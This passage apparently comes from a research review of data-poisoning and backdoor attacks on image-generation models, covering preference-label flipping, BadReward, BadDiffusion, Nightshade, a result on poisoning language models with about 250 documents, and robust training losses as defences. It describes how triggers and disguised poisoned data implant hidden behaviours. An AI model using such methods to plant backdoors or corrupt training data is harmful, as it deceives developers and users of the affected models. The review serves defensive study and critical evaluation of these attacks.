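One heuristic practically tied with the better gradient result in lowering the average reward, and the other beat both gradient results. Wei and Zhang nevertheless describe the heuristics in the main text as weaker than the gradient method because they leave higher average rewards. In the appendix, they write that the heuristics leave a lower average reward but many more automobiles, the second most popular class, so the heuristics may be less thorough. The Pareto search did best but needed far more computing.

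I would not put much weight on the exact order.

The order is uncertain because each figure comes from one training run, and results varied a good deal between the random-flip runs. The comparison also leaves out random flips, so it does not show how much of the drop would have occurred if 20 per cent of the labels had been flipped at random.

If the heuristics hold up, an attacker needs little skill, because reversing the most clear-cut comparisons is enough. Those flips are probably also the easiest to notice, since almost no honest rater would prefer an image that everyone else dislikes. Wei and Zhang did not test whether a platform could detect any of their attacks. Twenty per cent may also not be the minimum. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026) showed for language models that an attacker can rework any existing label-flipping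 attack to achieve the same effect with fewer flips. The reduction was largest when the reward model used few features relative to the size of the dataset.

### Adding real images

Wei and Zhang then mixed different proportions of real CIFAR-10 images with the images selected under the gradient attack. The class shares moved back towards those of the real data but not towards airplanes. The same happened with a two-dimensional toy dataset of eight clusters with half the pairs flipped. A large amount of real data restored the original distribution, but the users' preferences were still not met.

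They conclude that real data fail to defend against the attack. This is too harsh if the aim is to limit the damage, because returning to equal class shares undoes much of what the attacker achieved. The test also lacks a comparison run with honest selection and the same amount of real data. In theory, real data limit honest users' influence too, so some of the shortfall in airplanes would probably have appeared without an attacker.

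### How far the set-up resembles a real platform

The reward in the experiments is artificial, because every simulated user ranks the ten classes in the same order and a blurred airplane gets the same reward as a sharp one. Real users disagree, which may change what an attacker can achieve. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) finds in theory that selection by several preferences leads to a compromise between them, whereas a single preference would narrow the output. Wei and Zhang did not test their attack against a mixture of preferences. Their algorithm also labels every honest comparison correctly, although in the theory honest users sometimes pick the image they like less.

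The experiments also favor the attacker. The attack assumes that both platforms' users share the same tastes; otherwise, some flipped labels would help the target. The program also overwrites honest labels, whereas a rival with fake accounts could only add false comparisons alongside the honest ones and would not know in advance how many would reach the training set. Finally, the generators are small models that produce tiny images without text prompts. The results make the attack plausible for larger systems but give no estimate of the resources it would require.

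### BadReward: poisoned preferences in text-to-image models

Duan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in the revised version of *The Alignment Illusion*, attacked much larger models. Developers often finish a text-to-image model by tuning it on human comparisons between images. The BadReward attack poisons those comparisons to plant a backdoor that an everyday phrase triggers. For example, a request for a picture of a CEO produces a picture of a bald CEO. The model goes through a single tuning stage, so there is no self-consuming loop.

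In the easier version, the attacker controls the labels and inserts complete records, each with a prompt, a preferred image that shows the target feature and a rejected image that does not. This requires no knowledge of the victim's models. In the harder version, the attacker can only submit pairs of images for other people to judge. The attacker takes a good image without the feature and changes each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255, so that a standard image encoder represents it much like an image that has the feature. The other image in the pair is plainly worse. Annotators honestly pick the better-looking image, and the tuning then rewards the hidden feature.

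The disguise fooled annotators in a small blind test. They preferred the altered image in 92 per cent of 120 pairs and flagged fewer than 1 per cent as odd. But the attacker needs a copy of the encoder and access to the annotation process. Duan and colleagues call access to the annotators a premise, "not a verifiable fact".

Duan and colleagues used this harder version for the main tests, poisoning 2 per cent of the preference data. The clean dataset contained 44,900 human comparisons. They tested the attack on SDXL, a diffusion model, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching model, tuning each in two ways. Flow-GRPO first trains a reward model on the comparisons, then generates groups of images and reinforces those that score above their group's average. Diffusion-DPO, a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses no separate reward model and adjusts the generator to make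 the preferred image in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

The poisoned reward models gave the higher score to the image with the target feature in at least 88 per cent of test pairs. The next table gives the percentage of generated images that showed the feature when the prompt contained the trigger, as judged by a majority of three AI models.

| Trigger → feature | SDXL, clean | SDXL, DPO | SDXL, reward model | SD 3.5, clean | SD 3.5, DPO | SD 3.5, reward model |
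|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| traffic accident → blood | 3 | 52 | 61 | 5 | 41 | 93 |
| attractive lady → black skin | 2 | 88 | 52 | 2 | 88 | 68 |
| CEO → bald | 5 | 54 | 63 | 9 | 92 | 65 |
| fruit → strawberry | 9 | 79 | 86 | 6 | 97 | 90 |
| cat → anime style | 4 | 83 | 53 | 0 | 16 | 2 |
| old → eyeglasses | 27 | 97 | 84 | 8 | 92 | 88 |

Duan and colleagues argue that tuning with a reward model amplifies a small bias, because the generator keeps earning rewards for the same feature. That may be how the attack works with a reward model, but it can also work without amplification. DPO has no such feedback, and it averaged 73 per cent across the twelve cases, compared with 67 per cent for tuning with a reward model.

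The attack failed for anime cats on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The clean model made none in 256 attempts, and reinforcement can only strengthen what a generator already produces. The same limit applies to attacks by dishonest voters. However, the feature can be rare in the clean model's output. Fewer than 2 per cent of the clean model's images for "attractive lady" showed black skin, and the reward-model attack raised this to 68 per cent.

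BadReward's 2 per cent and Wei and Zhang's 20 per cent are not directly comparable, because the two attacks differ in difficulty. BadReward concentrates its poison on prompts containing a particular phrase, where there are probably few unpoisoned comparisons to outweigh it, while Wei and Zhang's attacker has to overturn a preference found throughout the dataset.

Automatic tests on ordinary prompts would not have alerted a developer to the poisoning. Scores for prompt matching and visual appeal changed by less than 1 per cent, and FID against a set of images from another generator, Flux, improved slightly. On prompts with a trigger, FID worsened by 18 to 21 per cent and the appeal score fell by 5 to 6 per cent. Duan and colleagues attribute the change in FID to the new content.

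### The defences that Duan and colleagues tried

Filters on the finished images helped only when they were built to catch the target feature. With Q16, a detector of inappropriate images, the share of images that showed blood and passed the filter fell from 62 to 4 per cent, but Q16 rejected three quarters of all the images for that trigger, including 43 without blood. The Stable Diffusion Safety Checker lowered the share only to 59 per cent. For the other five features, neither filter lowered the share by more than 3 percentage points, which is unsurprising for harmless features such as a strawberry.

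Screening the training data did little better. Duan and colleagues tried six statistical detectors, and the best caught 24 per cent of the poisoned pairs when set to reject 5 per cent of clean ones. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs with 200 poisoned, that would remove about 48 poisoned pairs and 490 clean ones. Having new annotators check the labels would not help much either, because most would choose the altered image again. In experiments on language models, *Best-of-Venom* (2024) also found poisoned preferences hard to detect.

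### Replications and real cases

No independent replication of either attack seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest follow-up to Wei and Zhang comes from their own laboratory. Zhang and colleagues retrained pairs of CIFAR-10 diffusion models with two groups of simulated users, one preferring warm colours and the other cool ones. They also ran experiments on language models. As their theory predicts, more curation did not always improve alignment with users across these experiments, but none of the simulated users was malicious.

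Neither attack paper documents a case on a working platform. Wei and Zhang say in their plain-language summary that they "imagined a scenario" of two competing companies. Duan and colleagues built their own tuning pipelines for SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose developer has not reported using this kind of tuning for either model. However, they found that every image generator in their survey with a public technical report since August 2025 uses it. Potential targets therefore exist, but it is unknown how easily an outsider could get poisoned comparisons into their training data.

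## Can altered training images alone corrupt a diffusion model?

Someone who supplies training images can show a model anything, whereas dishonest votes can only steer it towards images it already produces. Experiments have found that a few hundred false or subtly altered images can make a text-to-image model draw the wrong subject for a chosen word, even if the attacker doesn't change the training code. The earliest attacks on diffusion models needed far more access.

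### Backdoors that need control of training

Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, introduced an attack called BadDiffusion. The attacker trains the model on clean images in the usual way, but also on poisoned examples that all lead to one target picture, y. As the noise increases, the attacker blends in a trigger image, g:

xₜ = √aₜ · y + (1 − √aₜ) · g + √(1 − aₜ) · n

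At the last step aₜ is nearly 0, which leaves only noise with the trigger added. The network has to predict the noise plus a scaled copy of the trigger, so it learns to remove both and arrive at y. Generation that starts from noise containing the trigger then produces the target picture, while ordinary noise produces ordinary pictures. TrojDiff (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) also links prepared noise to images the attacker chooses.

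On CIFAR-10, BadDiffusion worked over a wide range of poison rates, and FID on ordinary images stayed stable or improved when the rate was below 30 per cent. *VillanDiffusion* (2023), by the same three researchers, reports that a rate of about 10 per cent was enough for its attack to work on CIFAR-10, and 20 per cent on CelebA-HQ, a set of high-resolution portraits, though FID on CelebA-HQ rose by 25 to 85 per cent. But in the benchmark *BackdoorDM* (2025), both attacks did poorly on CelebA-HQ even with half the data poisoned, and FID on CIFAR-10 got worse as the poison rate rose. The benchmark's CelebA-HQ runs lasted 50 passes through the data, compared with 1,500 for VillanDiffusion, which may explain part of the difference.

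The poison rate matters little here, because an attacker who runs the training can choose any rate. The starting noise is a bigger obstacle, because the victim's own computer normally draws it at random and an outsider cannot insert a trigger. Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026) argue in *TEMPO-Diffusion* that such attacks therefore have little practical value.

### Backdoored models that poison other models

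Aiken and colleagues designed an attack that needs no control over the starting noise, although the attacker still has to train the model and publish it. During training, the trigger appears in the noise only within a chosen range of steps, and it leads to a bad image only for a single "victim" class. Once the model is in use, ordinary random noise causes some of the victim-class images to come out bad. The attack targets people who download the model to generate extra training images for an image classifier.

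The experiments tested the attack on CIFAR-10, on German traffic signs and on CALISA, a new set of US and Canadian signs. In the main version, a request for the victim class sometimes produced an image of a different class with a magenta square on it. With standard DDPM sampling, the square appeared in 28.5 per cent of images generated for the victim class on CIFAR-10, 22.3 per cent on the German signs and 2.7 per cent on CALISA. It almost never appeared when other classes were requested, and FID changed by about one point at most.

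Aiken and colleagues then trained classifiers on the generated images. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell by less than 1.5 points, but when the test images carried the magenta square, the attack succeeded 91 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, 80 per cent on the German signs and 100 per cent on CALISA. The CALISA classifier had 1,000 generated images per class, so at a rate of 2.7 per cent, about 27 marked images were enough for the attack to succeed.

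The square was supposed to mislead the classifier about only one class, but it affected other classes too. A magenta square is also easy to notice, and Aiken and colleagues did not test subtler marks. Their text mentions an accuracy loss of about 12 per cent on CIFAR-10, but their results table shows a loss of between 1 and 5 points across all versions of the attack.

### False captions and nothing else

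In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested whether poisoned data can corrupt a diffusion model without any change to training or sampling. The five earlier attacks they reviewed, including BadDiffusion and TrojDiff, all altered the training objective. Their own test followed BadNets, a classic attack on image classifiers in which the attacker puts the same small mark on pictures of various things and gives them all the same wrong label.

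Pan and colleagues continued training Stable Diffusion on two small datasets. ImageNette has ten classes, including churches, golf balls and garbage trucks, and Caltech15 has fifteen classes with 200 images each. For ImageNette, they stamped a black-and-white square on a percentage of the pictures that did not show garbage trucks and captioned them "A photo of a garbage truck". They left the pictures of real garbage trucks unstamped. For Caltech15, the false caption was for binoculars.

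The researchers then generated 1,000 images from the false caption and used classifiers to check each image's subject and whether it contained the mark. The table's "training" column is calculated from their formula, assuming that ImageNette's classes are equally large.

| Dataset and share of other images poisoned | Training images with the target caption that carry the mark | Outputs with mark and wrong subject | Outputs with mark and right subject | All outputs with mark |
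|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, 5% | 31% | 34% | 16% | 50% |
| ImageNette, 10% | 47% | 54% | 19% | 73% |
| Caltech15, 5% | 41% | 53% | 38% | 90% |
| Caltech15, 10% | 58% | 70% | 24% | 94% |

Data alone can corrupt a diffusion model, and the damage is easy to miss. At a 10 per cent poisoning rate, FID on the other captions was 22.9 for both the clean and the poisoned ImageNette models, so a developer would see the problem only by asking for a garbage truck. Still, this is not a well-hidden backdoor, because an everyday request triggers it and the square appears only in the output. Pan and colleagues did not test a rare phrase that only the attacker would use.

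### Why the mark spreads

In every row of the table, the mark is more common in the outputs than in the training images with the same caption. Pan and colleagues call this trigger amplification. The attacker moved all the marked images to a single caption, where they made up 47 per cent of the examples, and 73 per cent of the outputs were marked. Comparing that 73 per cent with the 10 per cent poison rate would exaggerate the amplification.

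Most of that increase comes from images that correctly show a garbage truck but add a square, a combination that no training image contained. The model seems to have learned to associate the caption with the truck and the square separately, and then combined them. On ImageNette, images with the wrong subject were only slightly more common than in the training data, which is roughly what one would expect from a model that fits its data well, including the false captions.

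Pan and colleagues identify conditions that strengthen the effect but do not prove what causes it. Stronger guidance produced more marked images, though it mattered less than the poison rate. Guidance is a standard technique for making images follow their captions more closely. At each step, the program predicts the noise with and without the caption and exaggerates the difference. This probably favours the square, because it occurs only with the target caption. Putting the mark on pictures that had near-copies in the training set raised the share of marked outputs by a further 1 to 6 percentage points. A more random sampling method reduced the number of marked images with the wrong subject.

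Two control experiments separate the effects of the caption and the mark. Training on unmarked images with false captions still made the model generate wrong subjects. Training on marked images with true captions produced extra marks but no wrong subjects, even though those images also carried invisible noise designed to fool a classifier. The noise had little effect on the diffusion model, so a perturbation that works on one kind of network may not work on another.

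Pan and colleagues also compared their data-only attack with BadT2I, which changes the training objective and adds a trigger to the text. When 10 per cent of a set of 500 cat and dog pictures was poisoned, the data-only attack put the mark in 25 per cent of outputs and BadT2I in 38 per cent. With 50 per cent poisoned, the figures were 76 and 88 per cent. The data-only attack marked fewer outputs, but it reached most of BadT2I's rate without access to the training code.

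Poisoning a diffusion model's training data does not always harm a classifier trained on the model's output. With 1 per cent of ImageNette poisoned, a classifier trained directly on the poisoned data misclassified pictures containing the square 87 per cent of the time. A classifier trained on the diffusion model's images did so less than 1 per cent of the time, because most of the generated images with the square showed the right subject. With 5 per cent poisoned, the second classifier's error rate rose to 56 per cent. Results also varied between datasets. For a fainter mark on Caltech15, the rate was 48 per cent even at the lowest level of poisoning.

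### Nightshade

ImageNette and Caltech15 are much smaller than the datasets used to train commercial image generators, where one per cent would mean millions of images. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) pointed out that an attacker who wants to corrupt one word has to counteract only the clean images for that word and closely related words. In LAION-Aesthetic, a public dataset of 600 million captioned images, they found that "dog" is associated with about 0.1 per cent of the images, and that more than 92 per cent of nouns are associated with fewer than 240,000 images each.

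Shan and colleagues first tried plain false captions on a model they trained from scratch on a million image-caption pairs, with an average of 2,260 clean images related to each concept. Adding 500 pictures of something else under a concept's name made the model fail 82 per cent of the time, according to human raters, and adding 1,000 raised this to 98 per cent. But a program that checks whether captions match their images can catch many of these false pairs.

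Nightshade hides the mismatch between image and caption with the same kind of slight pixel changes as BadReward. It starts with a real photograph of a dog and a truthful caption, then alters the photograph so that people still see a dog but the model's image encoder produces a compact code much like a cat's. Stable Diffusion trains on these codes instead of the pixels, so its training pairs the word "dog" with something close to a cat. After training on enough of these examples, the model produces a cat when asked for a dog.

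A small number of altered images can outweigh many clean ones because they all push the model in the same direction. Clean photographs of dogs differ in breed, pose and background, and their captions mention many other things, so their effects on the model partly cancel out. Nightshade alters its dog images so that their features all resemble those of the same typical cat, and it uses captions that focus on the targeted word.

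Shan and colleagues attacked 121 objects and art styles on four models. They counted an attack as successful when an automatic classifier assigned the output to a different concept, which happened less than 8 per cent of the time with clean models. With 50 altered images per concept, the attack succeeded 70 to 80 per cent of the time. On SDXL, 100 images gave 85 per cent and 300 gave 97 per cent. The attacker didn't need a copy of the victim's model. With 200 altered images made using one model, the attack succeeded against another at least 72 per cent of the time.

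The SDXL figures come from a model that was trained on 100,000 more images after its main training. Only about 100 of those would be paired with a word as common as "dog", so the attacker's 100 images roughly matched the number of clean ones in that round. The result is still striking because the pretrained models had already been trained on an average of 986,000 related images per concept. It does not mean that 100 images would be enough if a developer mixed them into the full original training set.

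The damage also spread beyond the chosen word. With 100 altered images for one concept on SDXL, the failure rate was 76 per cent for its closest neighbours, such as "puppy" for "dog", but only 5 per cent for distant concepts. A single attack mostly made the model generate the wrong subject, but images of the correct subject were also worse, including one of a dog with six legs. Many attacks at once ruined image quality. FID, which rises as quality falls, went from 15.0 to 39.6 when Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts, and to 47.4 with 500, close to the 49.4 they measured for pure noise.

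### How well do protective changes last?

Shan and colleagues intended Nightshade for artists and other copyright owners, whose requests not to copy their work are easy for AI developers to ignore. It is meant to make unauthorised copying risky enough that developers avoid protected images or pay for them. Even a developer who detects and removes the altered images does what the artists want. Nightshade was released as an application and downloaded 250,000 times in the first five days. This shows demand for protection, but not that Nightshade has damaged any commercial model.

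The researchers poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 images and then trained it on 200,000 clean ones. In their own tests, the attack still succeeded 84 per cent of the time, and the filters they tried made little difference.

Later work on personalisation is less encouraging for artists. Personalisation means teaching an existing model a new object or style from a few pictures. Textual inversion, a popular method, does this by adjusting only the numerical code for a single new word, leaving the model unchanged. Artists can make small changes to their pictures to disrupt this learning. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies how such changes work.

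They found that the disruption happens mainly at the lower-middle noise steps, roughly the first 600 of 1,000. When there is almost no noise, the network's best output is close to zero whatever the picture contains, so training barely changes the new word's code. When there is almost nothing but noise, the network can return its input, which again leaves little to learn. Most learning happens in between, towards the lower-noise end. Many protective changes are made by searching for pixel changes that raise the same training loss, so they are strongest in the same range.

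To check this, Styborski and colleagues measured the loss on 1,000 clean and 1,000 altered images at 21 noise levels. The alterations raised the loss at lower-middle noise levels but left it unchanged at zero and high noise. They also mapped which parts of a picture affected the new word's code. After training on clean images, the object stood out more clearly in these maps, but after training on altered ones, the maps were noisier and spread well beyond the object.

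This suggests that training only at the higher noise steps could get around the protection. Styborski and colleagues combined this with JPEG compression and a mask that limits learning to the object itself. Across six kinds of perturbation, the combination produced results as good as training on clean images, while JPEG compression alone did not.

I think this is a serious problem for artists, because they cannot strengthen the protection on a picture that someone has already copied, while the person training on it can wait for a better countermeasure. But we can't yet conclude that Nightshade no longer works. The explanation about noise steps applies most directly to changes that raise the training loss, but Nightshade changes the code that the encoder produces, and that altered code is the starting point at every noise level.

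### Some targets are easier than others

The success of a poisoning attack can vary widely with its target. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 900 attacks on classifiers, each meant to make the model misclassify one particular airplane photograph. The average success rate was 79 per cent, but 59 per cent of the attacks succeeded in every trial and 17 per cent succeeded less than 40 per cent of the time. The hardest photographs to attack were those that a model trained on clean data classified consistently throughout training.

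They offer much less evidence on diffusion models, only a few examples. They tested an attack in which textual inversion learns the style of a copyrighted picture from an innocent-looking one. It worked for a street scene in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, but failed when they heavily blurred the innocent-looking picture or chose a copyrighted picture with a simpler layout. Shan and colleagues likewise found that plain false captions worked better against rarer concepts, and better against art styles than against objects. An artist or developer therefore cannot estimate their own risk from Nightshade's average results.

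### Does the dose depend on a fraction or a count?

The evidence for a fixed count is the earlier finding that about 250 planted documents can manipulate language models of very different sizes. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this on models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch. Larger models were trained on more text, with the largest receiving over 20 times as much as the smallest. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked with 250 documents, which made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text, but failed with 100.

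With Nightshade, by contrast, the number of altered images needed for a 90 per cent success rate rose in proportion to the number of clean images related to the concept. Shan and colleagues found that it averaged about 2 per cent of the clean images in tests on their small model. If the same ratio held for a concept with 986,000 clean images, the attacker would need about 20,000 altered ones, which is a large number for one artist but feasible for an organised group.

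Pan and colleagues' results also suggest that the fraction of poisoned images matters more than the number. At a 10 per cent poison rate, Caltech15 contained 280 poisoned images and ImageNette contained roughly 850. Yet models trained on Caltech15 generated the wrong subject more often, and there the poisoned images made up a larger share of the target caption's examples. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

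These findings may differ because of how often the trigger appears in clean data. Souly and colleagues used a phrase that ordinary text hardly ever contains, so adding clean text did not weaken the poison's effect. Nightshade targets a word in everyday use, such as "dog", and every additional correctly labelled picture of a dog reinforces the word's usual meaning. If this explanation is right, poisoning a diffusion model with a rare trigger phrase should also take only a fixed number of images, however large the training set.

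The experiments with Nightshade and with false captions cannot show whether a fixed number of poisoned images is enough to attack a rare phrase, however large the dataset, because both attack ordinary words. A proper test would follow Souly and colleagues by training diffusion models of several sizes on increasingly large datasets, with the same number of poisoned images in each, and would target both a rare phrase and a common word. If a fixed number were enough for the rare phrase, collecting more clean images would protect against attacks on common words but not against hidden triggers.

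## Why do outliers harm diffusion training, and can a different loss prevent it?

One way to reduce the influence of bad images is to add clean ones. Another is to change the training loss so that suspicious images count for less. The standard DDPM loss is a squared error, which gives the most influence to the images that the network predicts worst. Outliers are examples that lie far from the rest of the data.

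An image's influence on training depends on the slope of the loss. For noise n and an estimate n̂, the slope of ‖n − n̂‖² is 2(n̂ − n), so doubling the error doubles the image's influence. An image with ten times the usual error has as much influence as ten ordinary images that all push the network in the same direction. *RDDPM* (2025), which adapts the DDPM to find anomalies in images, attributes the standard model's sensitivity to anomalous training data to this growth in influence.

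### Averages and medians

Many different originals could have produced the same noisy picture. The network can give only one answer, and the squared error is smallest when that answer is the average of the possible originals. Suppose there are ten equally likely originals, and at one pixel nine of them have a brightness of 0.2 and a corrupted one has a brightness of 1. The best prediction under squared error is the average, 0.28. Under absolute error it is the median, 0.2, which stays the same however extreme the corrupted value is.

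*Euclidean Distance-based Flow Matching* (Heilmann and Ochs, 2026) applies this idea to flow matching, in which a network learns the velocity that carries noise to an image, normally by minimising squared error. The paper minimises the distance instead of its square. The best prediction is then the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the possible velocities.

How well this works depends on γ, the probability that a given noisy picture came from a bad image. Under squared error, bad data shift the prediction by γ times the distance between the bad and clean averages, and that distance has no upper limit. With the geometric median, the shift has a limit as long as γ is below one half. The limit is a constant that depends only on the clean data, multiplied by 2(1 − γ)/(1 − 2γ). This factor is 2.25 when γ is 10 per cent, 11 when it is 45 per cent, and infinite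 at 50 per cent.

When a picture is almost pure noise, γ is close to the share of bad images in the whole dataset. As the noise clears, it becomes easier to tell which kind of image the picture came from, and γ moves towards 0 or 1. The median can therefore steer generation away from bad images while there is still a lot of noise, but not once the picture already looks like one of them.

The method also has a drawback on clean data. In theory, training with squared error produces a model that reproduces its training distribution exactly, but training with the plain distance doesn't guarantee this. Heilmann and Ochs accept this drawback because a model that reproduces its training distribution exactly also reproduces the contamination. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the plain distance had a clear advantage when contamination was severe.

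### Giving large errors less weight

Li and Dong (2026), in *Robust Diffusion Models via Divergence-Induced Weighted Denoising*, derive a family of robust losses for the DDPM. At each step, the training image determines a Gaussian distribution for the slightly less noisy picture, and the network predicts another Gaussian with the same covariance. The distance between their means gives a single number, the mismatch:

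m = w · ‖n − n̂‖²

The factor w depends only on the noise schedule. The KL divergence between the two Gaussians is exactly m, which gives the usual weighted squared error.

Other divergences turn the same mismatch into a different loss. If r is the ratio of the two probability densities, then log r follows a normal distribution with mean −m and variance 2m when the less noisy picture comes from the network's Gaussian. The average of √r is therefore exp(−m/4), and the squared Hellinger distance, in Li and Dong's scaling, is

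2 · E[(√r − 1)²] = 4(1 − exp(−m/4))

This loss cannot exceed 4. Its slope with respect to m, exp(−m/4), weights the image's ordinary training signal. Under KL the weight is always 1. Li and Dong also test the negative exponential divergence (NED), whose weight has no simple formula but approaches e/(4√m) · exp(−m/4) for large m.

The table gives the weights for three mismatches, calculated from these definitions. It also gives the pull on the network, which is the weight times √m because the error grows with √m.

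| Mismatch m | Weight: KL | Weight: Hellinger | Weight: NED | Pull: KL | Pull: Hellinger | Pull: NED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 2.0 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 3.5 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Under KL, an image with a mismatch of 12 influences training three and a half times as strongly as one with a mismatch of 1. Under the Hellinger loss, it influences training about a fifth as strongly, and under NED, less than a tenth as strongly.

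A developer who adopts the method has to choose the scale of m carefully. Li and Dong's formula adds up the squared errors for all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. By a calculation from their noise schedule, m for an untrained network would then be about 17 halfway through the schedule and about 1,500 at the least noisy step. The Hellinger weight at that step would be practically zero, so the network would learn nothing there. Averaging the errors instead would keep m at about 0.5 or less and the Hellinger weight above 0.88, so the loss would hardly differ from the standard one. Li and Dong also warn that the weights may suppress useful examples early in training, when all errors are large.

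### How strong is the evidence?

Li and Dong trained a 35-million-parameter DDPM on CIFAR-10 for 100,000 steps. They replaced up to 30 per cent of the training images with an equal mix of four kinds of damaged image: those with a patch of noise, blur, scattered black and white pixels, or altered contrast. They measured FID against clean test images. The figures below are means and standard deviations over three random seeds.

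| Share of images damaged | KL | Hellinger | NED |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35.4 ± 12.3 | 31.8 ± 1.7 | 32.4 ± 2.4 |
| 10% | 48.8 ± 11.0 | 40.5 ± 5.7 | 39.8 ± 3.8 |
| 20% | 67.7 ± 32.6 | 66.5 ± 27.9 | 62.2 ± 18.3 |
| 30% | 93.0 ± 29.6 | 91.9 ± 33.4 | 77.5 ± 19.7 |

At 30 per cent, NED improved on KL by 15.5 points. If the runs are independent, the standard error of that difference is √(29.6²/3 + 19.7²/3), or about 20.5 points, so chance could easily explain the gap. With this much variation, a gap of 15.5 points would need about 21 runs of each loss to reach twice its standard error. The Hellinger loss improved on KL by only 1.1 points.

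The three losses shared the same seeds, so comparing them seed by seed might have given a clearer answer. If NED had beaten KL by a similar margin on every seed, three runs would be more persuasive than the standard error suggests, but Li and Dong don't list KL's score for each seed. The direction of the results offers some support for NED, which had a lower FID than KL at all three levels of damage on CIFAR-10 and again on CIFAR-100, where NED scored 75.3 and KL 98.0 at 30 per cent. The CIFAR-100 figures come from one seed, and on that dataset the Hellinger loss did slightly worse than KL at both 10 and 30 per cent.

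Li and Dong also claim that the new losses outperform two standard robust losses. Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, and clipped squared error stops growing at a fixed threshold. With 30 per cent of images damaged, FID was 94.0 for Huber, 90.5 for clipping, 56.2 for Hellinger and 55.1 for NED. But this comparison used a single seed, on which the new losses did unusually well. If these runs were included in the three-seed means, Hellinger averaged about 110 on the other two seeds and NED about 89. Li and Dong also used default thresholds for the older losses and acknowledge that tuning might narrow the gap.

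The experiment provides little evidence about deliberate attacks, because the damage was random and some of it may not produce large errors. A blurred picture contains little fine detail and is probably easier to denoise than a sharp one, so the robust losses would tend to keep it at nearly full weight. Li and Dong write that their method may partly mitigate poisoning, but they did not test this, and they do not prove a limit on how much harm a given share of bad data can do.

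### Older robust losses

Two years earlier, Khrapov, Popov and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Diffusion Models's Data-Corruption Resistance using Scheduled Pseudo-Huber Loss*, had proposed a smooth version of Huber loss with a threshold that changes with the noise level. For an error x and a threshold δ, the loss is

δ² · (√(1 + x²/δ²) − 1)

This loss is close to half the squared error when the error is much smaller than δ, but the pull of a much larger error levels off at δ. An outlier therefore keeps a limited influence, whereas under the Hellinger loss its influence falls almost to zero. Khrapov and colleagues set δ low at high noise levels, where they consider the model most vulnerable, and raise it as the noise falls so that the last steps can restore fine detail. Li and Dong tested a Huber loss with a fixed threshold, so their comparison does not cover this version.

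Khrapov and colleagues tested the scheduled loss on personalisation, teaching Stable Diffusion 1.5 seven characters, styles and landscapes from small sets of pictures. They replaced up to 45 per cent of each set with pictures of something else, then measured how far the output's similarity to the clean pictures fell compared with clean training. At 45 per cent, the scheduled loss did better than squared error on the five subjects where the wrong pictures did serious harm under squared error. For one landscape, similarity fell by 0.06 instead of 0.38. The scheduled loss did worse on the other two subjects, where similarity fell by 0.13 and 0.22, compared with 0.01 and 0.00 under squared error.

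They also adapted a speech model to 14 new voices, using 16 recordings of the right speaker and four of someone else for each voice. The scheduled loss produced fewer samples that sounded unlike the intended speaker. They chose not to test their loss against poisoning tools such as Nightshade because that would look like an attempt to remove artists' protection. They expect the loss to fail when every picture in the set has been altered.

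*RDDPM* offers a harsher alternative, least trimmed squares, which ignores the largest errors in each batch. With a 90 per cent cut-off, the network learns only from the 90 per cent of the batch that it predicts best. But a DDPM batch mixes noise levels, and noise is hardest to predict when there is very little of it, so trimming may discard good images that happened to receive little noise.

### Allowing the model to leave outliers out

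*A High-Quality Robust Diffusion Framework for Corrupted Dataset* (Dao, Ta and colleagues, 2023) changes the training goal to one based on unbalanced optimal transport. Standard optimal transport rearranges one distribution into another while minimizing a total penalty that grows with the distance probability is moved. The unbalanced version allows some probability to remain unmatched, but adds a separate penalty for it. If an outlier is far from everything else, the penalty for leaving it unmatched is smaller than the penalty for matching it, so the model learns to leave it out.

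They built this into a denoising diffusion GAN, which uses adversarial training to generate a picture in a few large denoising steps. The next table compares the original model with the robust version after both were trained on CIFAR-10 photographs mixed with handwritten digits.

| Digits in the training data | FID, original | FID, robust | Digits in the output, original | Digits in the output, robust |
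|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.76 | 3.43 | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 8.81 | 4.37 | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| 7% | 9.55 | 5.17 | 6.9% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 14.77 | 6.98 | 9.8% | 3.8% |

The original model produced the digits about as often as they appeared in its training data, while the robust version produced less than half as many. The robust version's FID was already better on clean data (2.95 against 3.75), which explains a small part of the difference.

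Dao and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the outlier and clean distributions closer together, which makes outliers harder to recognise and filter out at the noisier steps. They therefore train the network to predict the finished image from each noisy picture, rather than a slightly less noisy picture, because the outlier digits stand out in the finished image. When digits made up 5 per cent of the training data, this lowered FID from 6.94 to 4.37.

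The benefit shrank when the outliers resembled the genuine data. For portraits mixed with 5 per cent digits, the robust version improved FID from 12.95 to 9.29. When the outliers were upside-down portraits, it improved FID only from 6.48 to 5.99. These results come from a model with adversarial training, so an ordinary DDPM might not benefit as much.

### A guarantee against deliberate changes

None of these experiments involved an attacker who adapts to the defence. In *Robust Score Matching*, Schwank, McCormack and Drton (2025) prove a result that covers such an attacker, though for much simpler models. Score matching fits a model by matching the slope of its log-probability to that of the data. Diffusion training is a form of score matching in which the network learns this slope from data with added noise.

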